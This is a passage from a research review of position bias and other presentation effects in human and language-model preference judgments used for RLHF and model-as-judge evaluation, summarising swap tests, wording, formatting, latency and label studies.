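How much bias there was depends on the other direction, which the published comparison leaves out. Let F be the share of pairs in which a worker picks the favoured slot both times, and L the share in which the worker picks the other slot both times. In the remaining pairs the worker picks the same answer twice, once in each slot, so these cancel. Over all comparisons, then,

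favoured slot's share = 0.5 + (F − L) / 2.

With F = 0.20, L could be anything from 0 to 0.20, and the favoured slot's share is between 50% and 60%. Even 60% is far below the 86% in Copilot Arena. But workers saw both orders in one sitting, so some may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would hide part of the bias.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and machine judgments in many languages, included a smaller check of this kind, repeating a random 10% of the comparisons with the options swapped. The human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases on average, and people showed no particular preference for either option overall. With fewer than 10% of verdicts changing, F and L together are below 0.10, so the formula puts the favoured slot's share at no more than about 55%. The true figure could be lower, because some verdicts will have changed through carelessness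 or indecision. People could also decline to name a winner, which let them avoid choosing in close cases, where position is most likely to matter.

The *PARIKSHA* check is also reassuring because repeating comparisons with the responses swapped can reveal individual biases that cancel out in the overall split. If half the annotators always picked the first response and the other half always picked the second, each slot would win 50% of the time, but the labels would be worthless. Swapping the responses would expose this because every verdict would switch to the other response.

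### Even splits that measure something else

Some published figures on how often humans chose each response slot cannot show whether those judges had a position bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report that humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a collection of 27,734 pairs, while three language models leaned towards it. But they built the collection from three existing datasets of human preferences, and randomly decided which response in each pair to call A and which to call B after the humans had made their judgments. This guarantees a split close to 50%, however biased the original judges were, because the new labels are unrelated to the slots in which people saw the responses.

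An uneven split of correct answers between the two positions can also look like position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well people and language models understand persuasion, the correct answer was in the second position in most of the examples that the human annotators saw, so a person who got everything right would appear to prefer that position. *PerSo* therefore warns against reading the human figures as position bias. HelpSteer2-Preference has the same problem, but in *PerSo* the position of the better answers is known.

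### Why the effects differ so much

Four of these sources allow at least a rough estimate on a common scale. The last column gives the offset that would produce each share if the two responses in every pair were equally good.

| Setting | Share won by the favoured slot | Offset δ |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers accepting code completions | 86% (top) | 1.8 |
| Paid annotators who first rated each response | 53% (second), perhaps due to quality | 0.13 |
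| Crowd workers who saw each pair in both orders | 50–60% | 0–0.4 |
| Multilingual comparisons, some repeated in reverse | at most about 55% | at most about 0.2 |

Part of the difference could come from how close the pairs were in quality. Koo and colleagues drew their pairs at random from models of very different ability, so many of the comparisons must have been easy, and position matters less when one answer is plainly better. An offset of 0.4 would produce a 60 to 40 split between equally good responses. If attentive readers would prefer one response 95% of the time, the same offset gives the favoured slot only 52% of choices, averaged over both orders. A small measured effect can therefore be consistent with a larger one on close pairs.

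However, how close the pairs were can't explain the whole gap between programmers and paid annotators. With an offset of 1.8, the favoured slot would win about 62% of choices even if every pair were as lopsided as 95 to 5. In HelpSteer2-Preference it won 53%, even though the annotators called one response only slightly better in a third of the tasks and ended with no overall preference in another 22%. If they had been as sensitive to position as the programmers, the imbalance between the slots would have been far larger.

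Effort seems a more likely reason. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had to rate both responses and justify their choice in writing, which is hard to do after reading only one. Koo and colleagues' workers had instructions to open both answers. The programmers had nothing to gain from reading a second completion once the first was good enough, and they could fix small faults after inserting it. A vote for the top completion therefore shows that the programmer found it acceptable, but is little evidence that the bottom one was worse.

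The settings also differ in many other ways. One study used short pieces of code, while the others used mostly prose. The programmers were volunteers in the middle of their own work, they could reject both options with no effort, and one option took an easier keystroke to choose than the other. Any of these differences could have enlarged or reduced the effect, and none of the studies varied them one at a time. Unlike the eye-tracking experiments on search results, these studies didn't track what people read, so how much they skipped is a guess based on decision times.

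The direction of the effect is just as uncertain. It is well established that judges favour the top completion in one unusual interface, but the evidence that they favour the second response comes from a dataset where differences in quality may explain the preference. If annotators favour the first response because they skip some of the reading, and the second because it is fresher in their memory, the same annotator could favour the first when hurried and the second when careful. Testing that would require showing the same pairs to two groups and having only one group rate each response before choosing.

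## How question wording and other display choices change answers

Besides the order of two responses, an interface designer chooses the question, the answer scale, the typeface and when each response appears, and may reveal which model wrote each one. Survey research gives good reason to expect these choices to affect people's answers. In the standard example, cited in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people choose differently after reading about a "90% survival rate" than after reading about a "10% mortality rate", although both describe the same outcome.

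### Steering people towards a standard

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of steering people's comparisons. Participants first learned how a grid-based delivery game scores a vehicle's path, for instance −1 point for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination. They then compared short paths from the game, not pieces of text.

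There are at least two sensible ways to compare such paths. One is by the total score so far, which the researchers call "partial return". Another is by the shortfall from the best possible decisions, which they call "regret". Suppose one path picks up a coin but adds two moves to the whole journey, while another heads straight for the destination. After three moves, neither vehicle has arrived, and the coin path has a score of −2 while the direct path has −3. The coin path therefore has the higher partial return. But its detour has earned only one point and will lose two, so the direct path has lower regret.

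In one experiment, the screen displayed each path's total or its regret. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised judging paths by it. In the last, only the question changed. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the others read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended standard better than the control group's.

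| What changed | People per group | Judging by totals | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed numbers on screen | 39–43 | Better fit (p < 0.01) | Better fit (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Better fit (p < 0.01) | Better fit (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Better fit (p < 0.01) | No improvement |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Slightly better fit (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

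Showing the numbers on the screen had the intended effect on participants' answers, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. This experiment is a proof of concept, because a developer who could already compute such numbers would have little need for annotators.

Training people to judge by decisions did not carry over to a new game, in which they steered a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more trouble focusing and following their rule than those trained to judge by totals. Untrained people already followed the decision rule fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

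Wording had small effects, and not always the intended ones. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them think about where the vehicle ended up. Their answers instead shifted significantly towards judging by decisions, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual judgments rather than people, so one or two unusual participants could have influenced these results considerably.

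The distinction between totals and decisions mostly disappears in ordinary language model training, where annotators judge a single response rather than a sequence of moves. The experiments are therefore evidence that training annotators and rewording questions can change comparisons, but they don't show how much rewording would change comparisons of text.

### Better data or manufactured answers

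Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see these interventions as tools for getting better data. They think the interventions affect how people turn what they want into an answer, without changing what they want. They could test part of this in the game because participants had learned a fixed scoring system. The researchers fitted reward functions to the answers and checked how many points a vehicle following each function would earn.

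A closer fit to the rule did not always mean more useful data. People trained to judge by totals followed the rule closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from the control group. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what totals can reveal about the underlying reward. In the spaceship game, training people to judge by decisions improved the learned rewards without measurably improving the fit.

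A poem or a piece of advice has no scoring system. If annotators' labels fit a rule they were trained to follow, the training has worked, but the rule may still miss what annotators or users care about. The worry that framing creates the answer is therefore much more serious for text than for the game.

Vague questions also cause problems. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may answer consistently, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the difference, but more specific instructions can. For example, the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tell annotators to ignore safety and moral concerns when they judge helpfulness. This instruction makes sense if a separate label covers safety, but it would badly mislead anyone who trained on the helpfulness labels alone without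 knowing about it.

Telling annotators how their answers will be used can also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. Outsiders can rarely check what annotators were told. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, reviewed OpenAI's public technical reports and product documentation since 2017 and found that they contain too little information to evaluate its systems meaningfully from different points of view.

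Every question wording influences the answers, so it is better to judge a wording by whether the resulting model does well on a measure the wording did not influence, such as whether users solved their problem.

### Rating one response or comparing two

The answer format matters as well as the question. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for this reversal in judgments of language-model responses. They collected ratings of single responses on a seven-point scale and converted them into preferences (a 5 beats a 4). They then checked these against direct comparisons of the same pairs, in which annotators could also answer "equal".

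Across 500 human comparisons, the rating and comparison methods gave the same verdict only 40.6% of the time. In 45% of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they picked opposite winners. Ratings produced more ties (40.8%) than comparisons did (30.9%), probably because about four in five responses scored above the middle of the scale. Someone reading two responses together may still prefer one even if both scored 6.

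Bansal and colleagues conclude that the choice of format has a large effect on the feedback, but much of this apparent effect could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. When they checked one annotator's direct comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45% where only one side said "equal"). The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the labels behind them may not have been combined in the same way.

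The annotators' explanations suggest that the feedback format has some effect on their judgments. In one case, annotators who compared two responses chose the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the task.

The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, selection by the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points, and selection by the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. The advantage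 of comparisons disappeared, but the remaining difference is too small to show that ratings were better. A developer who evaluates with the format used for training may therefore overestimate what training achieved.

Later work on language models as judges mostly favours comparison over separate grading. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests judgments of web pages, different models generally agreed more than 75% of the time when comparing two pages but only 50–65% when grading one, though agreement may reflect a shared bias. *MENLO* (2025) offers more direct support. Models graded responses more accurately against a detailed rubric when they saw two together, and this helped more than giving them three graded examples. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports 4.5 times as much noise in separate scores as in comparisons. Yet its model judge picked the better response only 55–64% of the time, and its accuracy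 on the 53 pairs with the widest gap in quality was 56%, little better than chance.

### Leaving room for a tie

How often people declare a tie depends heavily on the material. People did so in 31% of Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, but took the "no preference" option in only 8–14% of cases in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), where they chose between descriptions of products or research papers.

When annotators can't mark a tie, they have to pick a winner even if two responses seem equal, and an incidental feature of the display may decide which one they pick. Suppose an annotator finds 31 of 100 pairs equal, and 60% of these forced choices go to the response the display favours. The favoured responses then win about 19 of the 31 pairs and lose about 12, and all 31 are recorded as ordinary preferences.

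Developers who allow ties have to decide how to handle them in training. Bansal and colleagues dropped them beforehand, which discards the information that the two responses are about equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a loss function that can count a tie as half a win for each response, so that training pulls the two scores together. Annotators can press a tie button to avoid reading the responses, but if they are forced to choose, their choices may be no more careful.

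### When the wrong response comes back

The display can also misreport an annotator's own decision, and Wu (2026) tested in *Aligning to Illusions* whether people notice. The experiment adapts a method from research on "choice blindness", in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then often explained why they had chosen the one they had rejected.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Each person was shown the response they had rejected four times. The page did not show the other response or an A or B label, either of which could have revealed the swap.

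People explicitly objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected. Their written reasons give a more mixed picture:

| What the written reason referred to | Trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
| Content of the response they had really chosen | 69 |
| Content of the swapped response | 42 |
| Nothing specific | 71 |

In one trial, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

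The 91% figure shows only that people did not report the swap, and they may still have had a preference. In about a third of the trials, the reason they wrote matched their original choice, so some of that preference remained. Eleven people objected at least once, and another nine described the swap only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or hesitated to say that the page was wrong. Language models classified the written reasons, and they counted a swap as undetected when the writer criticized the displayed response without saying that it was not the one they had chosen.

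Wu did not ask anyone to make the same comparison again, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have repeated their choices. The swap came after participants clicked, and ordinary annotation records that click. Participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is some separate evidence that many of these preferences were weak. The swaps do raise doubts about the common safeguard of asking annotators to confirm or explain their choice. It will probably miss many recording errors, and a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the label is right.

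Repeated judgments are better evidence of instability. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and found that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers studied 44 such cases in detail. They selected cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the sample shows that large changes occur but not how often.

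In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the team compared ratings of differently worded prompts that it considered equivalent. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 71% differed by no more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These figures rest on only three pairs of prompts, and some raters may have seen a real difference in meaning. A person's ratings can also change because they use the scale differently from one day to the next, even if they would always choose the same winner in a comparison.

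Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be reasonable even though the answers are inconsistent. But when the wording or the display changes the answer, a reward model should not learn that effect.

### Bold type and bullet points

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons in *From Lists to Emojis* and found that people favoured responses with more formatting. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred responses and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Emojis and links made little difference.

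As with length, these figures do not show that formatting led people to choose a response. Longer answers have more room for lists, and better models may use more formatting. To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues removed one formatting element from a response and asked several models to compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. The researchers did not repeat this test with people, so the size of the effect on human judges remains unknown.

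Bold titles attract clicks in search, where the search engine adds the bold type. In a chatbot's response, the model writes a pair of asterisks on each side of a word, and the interface turns them into bold type. A reward model receives only the asterisks. If annotators liked how the bold type looked, the reward model will learn to reward asterisks, even for an application that shows them as plain characters. Showing people the same text with and without rendering would separate the effect of the text from the effect of its display.

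An interface designer can't entirely prevent formatting from affecting preferences, because a list may make an answer easier to follow. A rater who prefers the answer for that reason is judging the response itself. The preference becomes a problem when the list makes a weak answer look thorough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking about specific qualities first, such as truthfulness, reduces the bias. They point to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored such qualities separately and bold text was only slightly more common in preferred responses than in the others (3.2% against 2.6%). However, the difference for lists in UltraFeedback (34.5% against 27.9%) was almost the same as in Arena.

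### Speed and model names

Response speed can also affect ratings, although unlike formatting it leaves no trace in the text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay as a sign of deliberation, although the longest waits sometimes caused frustration or doubts about reliability.

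*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports the opposite effect. Longer delays made conversational characters seem less competent, and 25 of 54 participants named fast responses as the main reason for their favourite. A pause may suggest thought when someone has asked for written advice but feels awkward in a conversation. So a developer cannot correct for speed by assuming that people always rate slower responses higher.

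In Tan and colleagues' study, each participant experienced only one delay and rated answers instead of choosing between them. The contrast might be stronger when two responses arrive at different speeds on the same screen. Unless the interface waits until both responses are ready before showing them, as Copilot Arena's did, a reward model could learn to reward the style of whichever model responded at the speed raters favoured.

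A visible model name could have a similar effect, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the share of Gemini's votes going to texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that real model names carry reputations, so it is hard to tell whether a judge favours its own work or a respected brand.

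*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the same model wrote both summaries but the labels credited one to a language model and the other to traditional machine learning. The labels changed up to 71% of an LLM judge's verdicts with one prompting method and almost none with another. People may react quite differently, but hiding the names takes little effort, and Arena does so until the user has voted.

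### Earlier items and tired annotators

Annotators usually judge many items in a row, and earlier items can change the standard they apply to later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next ones seemed more objective and got lower scores. This is one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and offensive language.

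Comparisons offer some protection against drift in how an annotator judges responses. An annotator who has become harsher will mark down both responses, which leaves the winner unchanged. But drift can still change the winner if the annotator begins to value different things, such as brevity after a run of long answers, or stops reading the second response.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in successive batches, and the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The increase was clear for two of them, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. This looks like people repeating labels without thinking, but a change in the texts could also lengthen runs by making one label more common. If labels occur in random order, the average run is 1.5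 when three labels are equally common and about 1.8 when they split 60%, 20% and 20%.

*Cascading Biases* (2022) found almost no sign of fatigue in a different task, in which people wrote questions about passages. The number of items a person had already completed barely correlated with shortcuts such as spending little time (−0.09) or picking the first option (0.02). Practice may have offset tiredness, and averaging over annotators could hide a few who got worse. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the layout of a labelling task changed the labels. It also described order and fatigue effects as suspected but not yet tested.

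Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could also change what annotators prefer. They suggest that people who work for long periods with disturbing material may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper contains a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data from annotators. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear whether people who compare responses work under similar conditions.

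The paper uses illustrative values to show why more labels might not help. If a fifth of judgments come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting response, the overall share of judgments favoring that response rises by 3 points however many labels the developer collects. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 annotators fall into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators.

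A direct test would hold the prompts, models and instructions constant, follow the same annotators over time, and check whether their preferences change with the material they have seen. This requires timestamps, annotator identities and work histories. Public preference datasets often include timestamps, but they rarely identify annotators reliably and almost never record their earlier work.

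## How order sways language models used as judges

A language model comparing two responses can change its verdict when the responses swap places. This happens even though the model processes every word of both, unlike a hurried annotator, who might favour the first response after skipping the second. The effect comes partly from how developers ask for the verdict and partly from how the model processes text.

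### Asking a model for a comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained reward models on comparisons from PaLM 2, Google's 2023 family of language models, instead of from people. Their prompt contains, in order, instructions, sometimes worked examples, the text to be summarised or answered, the two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one, so 0.6 and 0.4 is a mild preference for the response shown first. In a longer version, the model first explains which response is better, and the researchers add that explanation to the prompt before asking for the verdict.

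Other developers let the model answer freely and search its text for the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that looking only at the first token's probabilities overstated position bias in every condition tested. Three Qwen3 models began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing them to choose a letter at that point simply returned whichever response came first. The choice of method moved measured position bias by 42 points but changed the judges' accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the difference. The problem is probably smaller with Lee and colleagues' prompt, because its ending leaves little room for anything but a label.

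### Possible causes inside the model

Nearly all LLM judges are transformers, which build a representation of each token by drawing on other tokens, a process called attention. In most of them, a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first response without any information about the second, but can draw on the first when processing the second, so swapping the responses changes the computation for both.

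According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), this rule makes deeper layers attend increasingly to early tokens, because every later token can draw on them repeatedly. Position encodings, which tell the model where tokens are, can have the opposite effect. Many of them weaken the influence of distant tokens, which favours the text closest to the verdict, usually the second response. The balance between these two effects need not change steadily from the start of the prompt to its end.

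Large models do not follow the simplest version of this theory. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that a proof for networks made only of attention layers implies that attention collapses onto the first token as depth increases, which does not happen in large modern models. In these models, early and late text both have an advantage, and text in the middle of a long prompt does worst. The theory therefore allows a bias towards either the first or the second response. It also describes how much each position influences the judgment, rather than which response the judge will prefer. If a judge gives more weight to the first response, a strong first response should gain and one with an obvious mistake should suffer.

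The distance between each response and the instructions could also matter. In Lee and colleagues' prompt, the instructions are closer to the first response and the verdict is closer to the second, so a judge might apply the criteria more fully to the first response but be influenced more by the wording of the second. A direct test would keep the responses in place and move the question from above them to below them. If distance mattered much, longer responses should produce more bias, because they push everything further apart. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found only a very weak relationship between position bias and the length of the question, the responses or the whole prompt, which is indirect evidence against a large effect.

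Experiments that alter a model's internals give better evidence of a cause. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 41 judges and switched off a few attention heads, the components that determine which tokens a model draws on. Disabling the heads most involved in position bias reduced the gap between the slots by 33–54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. This shows that attention is part of the mechanism, but about half or more of the bias remained, and the experiment does not show why those heads came to favour a slot.

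*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows that a judge's internal activations from one order of the responses help predict whether its verdict would change in the other order. For each of four judges, a simple linear classifier using these activations did better than predictions made without them.

Part of the bias towards the first response may be a preference for its label, because an ordinary swap test always labels the first response "A" or "1". The order of labels also affects models' answers in tasks without competing responses. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reversed the list of categories a model could choose from, and this alone changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of classifications, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. Labelling the first response "B" and the second "A" in half of the prompts would separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

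Training is the remaining possible cause. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that made LLM judges popular, suggested that the bias came from either the training data or the left-to-right architecture, but did not determine which. Left-to-right models differ in which position they favor, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

### The first measurements

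The 2023 paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude. All of them showed strong position bias, mostly in favour of the first response.

Lee and colleagues gave three sizes of PaLM 2 the same pairs of summaries in both orders and found less uniform results. The last column below shows the favoured slot's share of all verdicts, calculated from their figures with the formula from the crowd workers' swap test.

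| Model | Same slot chosen in both orders | Slot favoured in those cases | Favoured slot's share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First (94%) | 58% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second (99%) | 77% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more by content. Size did not obviously determine which slot a model favored, though, since the largest model favored one and the two smaller models favored the other. The pairs were also fairly easy, because the researchers kept only summaries where a human annotator was highly confident about the winner. The same models would probably have chosen by slot more often on an unfiltered set.

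Shi and colleagues then ran a much larger study, collecting more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They took the tasks from MT-Bench, a collection of general chatbot questions, and DevBench, which covers software development. To measure random variation, they gave each judge some identical prompts three times. The most capable judges repeated their answer more than 95% of the time, so random variation could not account for verdicts that changed after a swap.

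The table shows five of the judges. "Lean" runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first response, to 1, for one that always picks the second.

| Judge | MT-Bench: same winner after swap | MT-Bench: lean | DevBench: same winner after swap | DevBench: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
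| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 0.30 | 66% | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on the chatbot questions, but on the software tasks one tended to favor the first answer and the other the second. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same winner after the answers were swapped in fewer than a quarter of the software comparisons.

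### Why close pairs suffer most

Shi and colleagues found that position bias grows as the difference in quality shrinks. They estimated this difference from each model's win rate against a fixed opponent, where 50% means the two are equally good. Judges were most consistent when the win rate was near 0% or 100%, and least consistent when it was near 50%.

Some of this pattern is built into the calculation. Shi and colleagues counted a verdict that changed after the swap as half a win for each side. If verdicts change on 40 of 100 pairs, the win rate cannot exceed 80%, so an extreme win rate is possible only when few verdicts change. But a win rate near 50% does not require inconsistent verdicts, since two models could each clearly win half of the pairs, so the low consistency found there is still evidence for the pattern. Further evidence, which does not depend on win rates, is that position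 bias was more common on pairs about which the 15 judges disagreed with one another.

A position offset would produce this pattern. Suppose a judge scores response A above response B by q, adds δ to whichever response comes first, and picks the one with the higher total. With δ = 0.5 and q = 2, A leads by 2.5 when it comes first and by 1.5 when it comes second, so it wins in both orders. With q = 0.3, A leads by 0.8 when it comes first but trails by 0.2 when it comes second, so whichever response comes first wins. Order decides exactly those pairs whose scores differ by less than δ before the offset is added.

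The same position offset can determine the verdict on 5% of the pairs in a dataset with obvious winners and 50% in a dataset of near-ties. Reinforcement learning produces many near-ties because the responses often come from the same model.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose pairs of responses that were close in quality. Two OpenAI judges gave average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when grading each response alone. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o-mini favoured the response shown first on 21 of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini favoured it on 17, which could easily be chance.

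How close two answers are in quality does not fully explain position bias. In a test of machine translation judges, *FiRE* (2026) found that sensitivity to order could not fully account for the judges' lower agreement with people on hard cases. It describes difficulty and position bias as partly separate problems. A constant bias toward one position also cannot explain why the bias of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro changed direction between tasks.

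### Newer judges

More recent models are usually less sensitive to order, but there are large exceptions. Wedgwood and colleagues gave their randomly ordered pairs to three models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. By the formula for swap tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure means that the model would choose whichever response came second in both orders for at least 22% of pairs. The researchers had removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which probably left a high proportion of close calls.

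This bias barely showed in the judges' agreement with human verdicts, the usual measure of a judge's quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with humans 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.1 and 70.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. If order mostly affects verdicts on close pairs, where the human label is itself nearly random, a judge can be quite biased and still agree with humans almost as often.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Large models and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps. But the gap was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both exceeded the 5 points predicted for them.

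*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) reports swap tests of twelve judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. On average, judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second slot in 4.2%. Most of this lean comes from small or older models. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first slot both times in 45.7% of decisions and the second in 3.5%. The figures were 2.2% and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.2% and 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 favored the second slot, choosing it both times in 6.1% of decisions and the first in 1.0%. Judges could also declare a tie, which gave them another option for close pairs.

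The judges' position bias was about three times as strong when they chose which response completed the user's request as when they chose which sounded more human. It was also stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences between languages to language alone, because the English part contains extra tasks and responses from older models.

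Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found an even wider range in an October reanalysis of *AI-AI Bias*, where models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same product, paper or film. The judges were older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Across 27 runs with usable records, order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from about 11% to 92%. Results also varied widely for the same judge on the same task. When Llama chose between product descriptions, order decided 72% of its choices if Llama had written the machine descriptions, but 26% if other models had.

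Order effects also appear in current models. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, to compare pairs of survey answers. When it saw each pair once, its probabilities matched human judgments less well than those of JEV, a commercial classification model. The difference disappeared once the researchers averaged over both orders, which suggests that GPT-6 Luna's probabilities changed with the order of the answers.

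### People and models on the same pairs

Two of the studies include human and machine verdicts on the same pairs, but neither shows whether people are more or less sensitive to order than these models. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, human verdicts split evenly between the slots because the slots were assigned at random after people had judged.

The *PRIMEAPE* annotators compared responses labelled A and B. Excluding ties, they preferred A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. But only one annotator judged each pair, and in only one order, so differences in quality could explain the preference for A, as in HelpSteer2-Preference.

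### Why no fixed correction works

GPT-4o-mini appears in three of these studies, and its direction depends on the study.

| Task for GPT-4o-mini | Result for the first slot | Result for the second slot |
|---|---|---|
| *PRIMEAPE*, seven languages | Won in both orders: 22.1% | Won in both orders: 6.7% |
| Yagubyan's close pairs | Favoured on 21 of 29 questions | Favoured or tied on 8 of 29 |
| *BayesJudge*, summaries | Won in both orders: 27 pairs | Won in both orders: 273 pairs |

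*BayesJudge* (2026) ran swap tests, which show a judge each pair in both orders, on summaries from SummEval, a standard test set. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned the same way, but much less. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements. Most leaned towards the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first and GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean.

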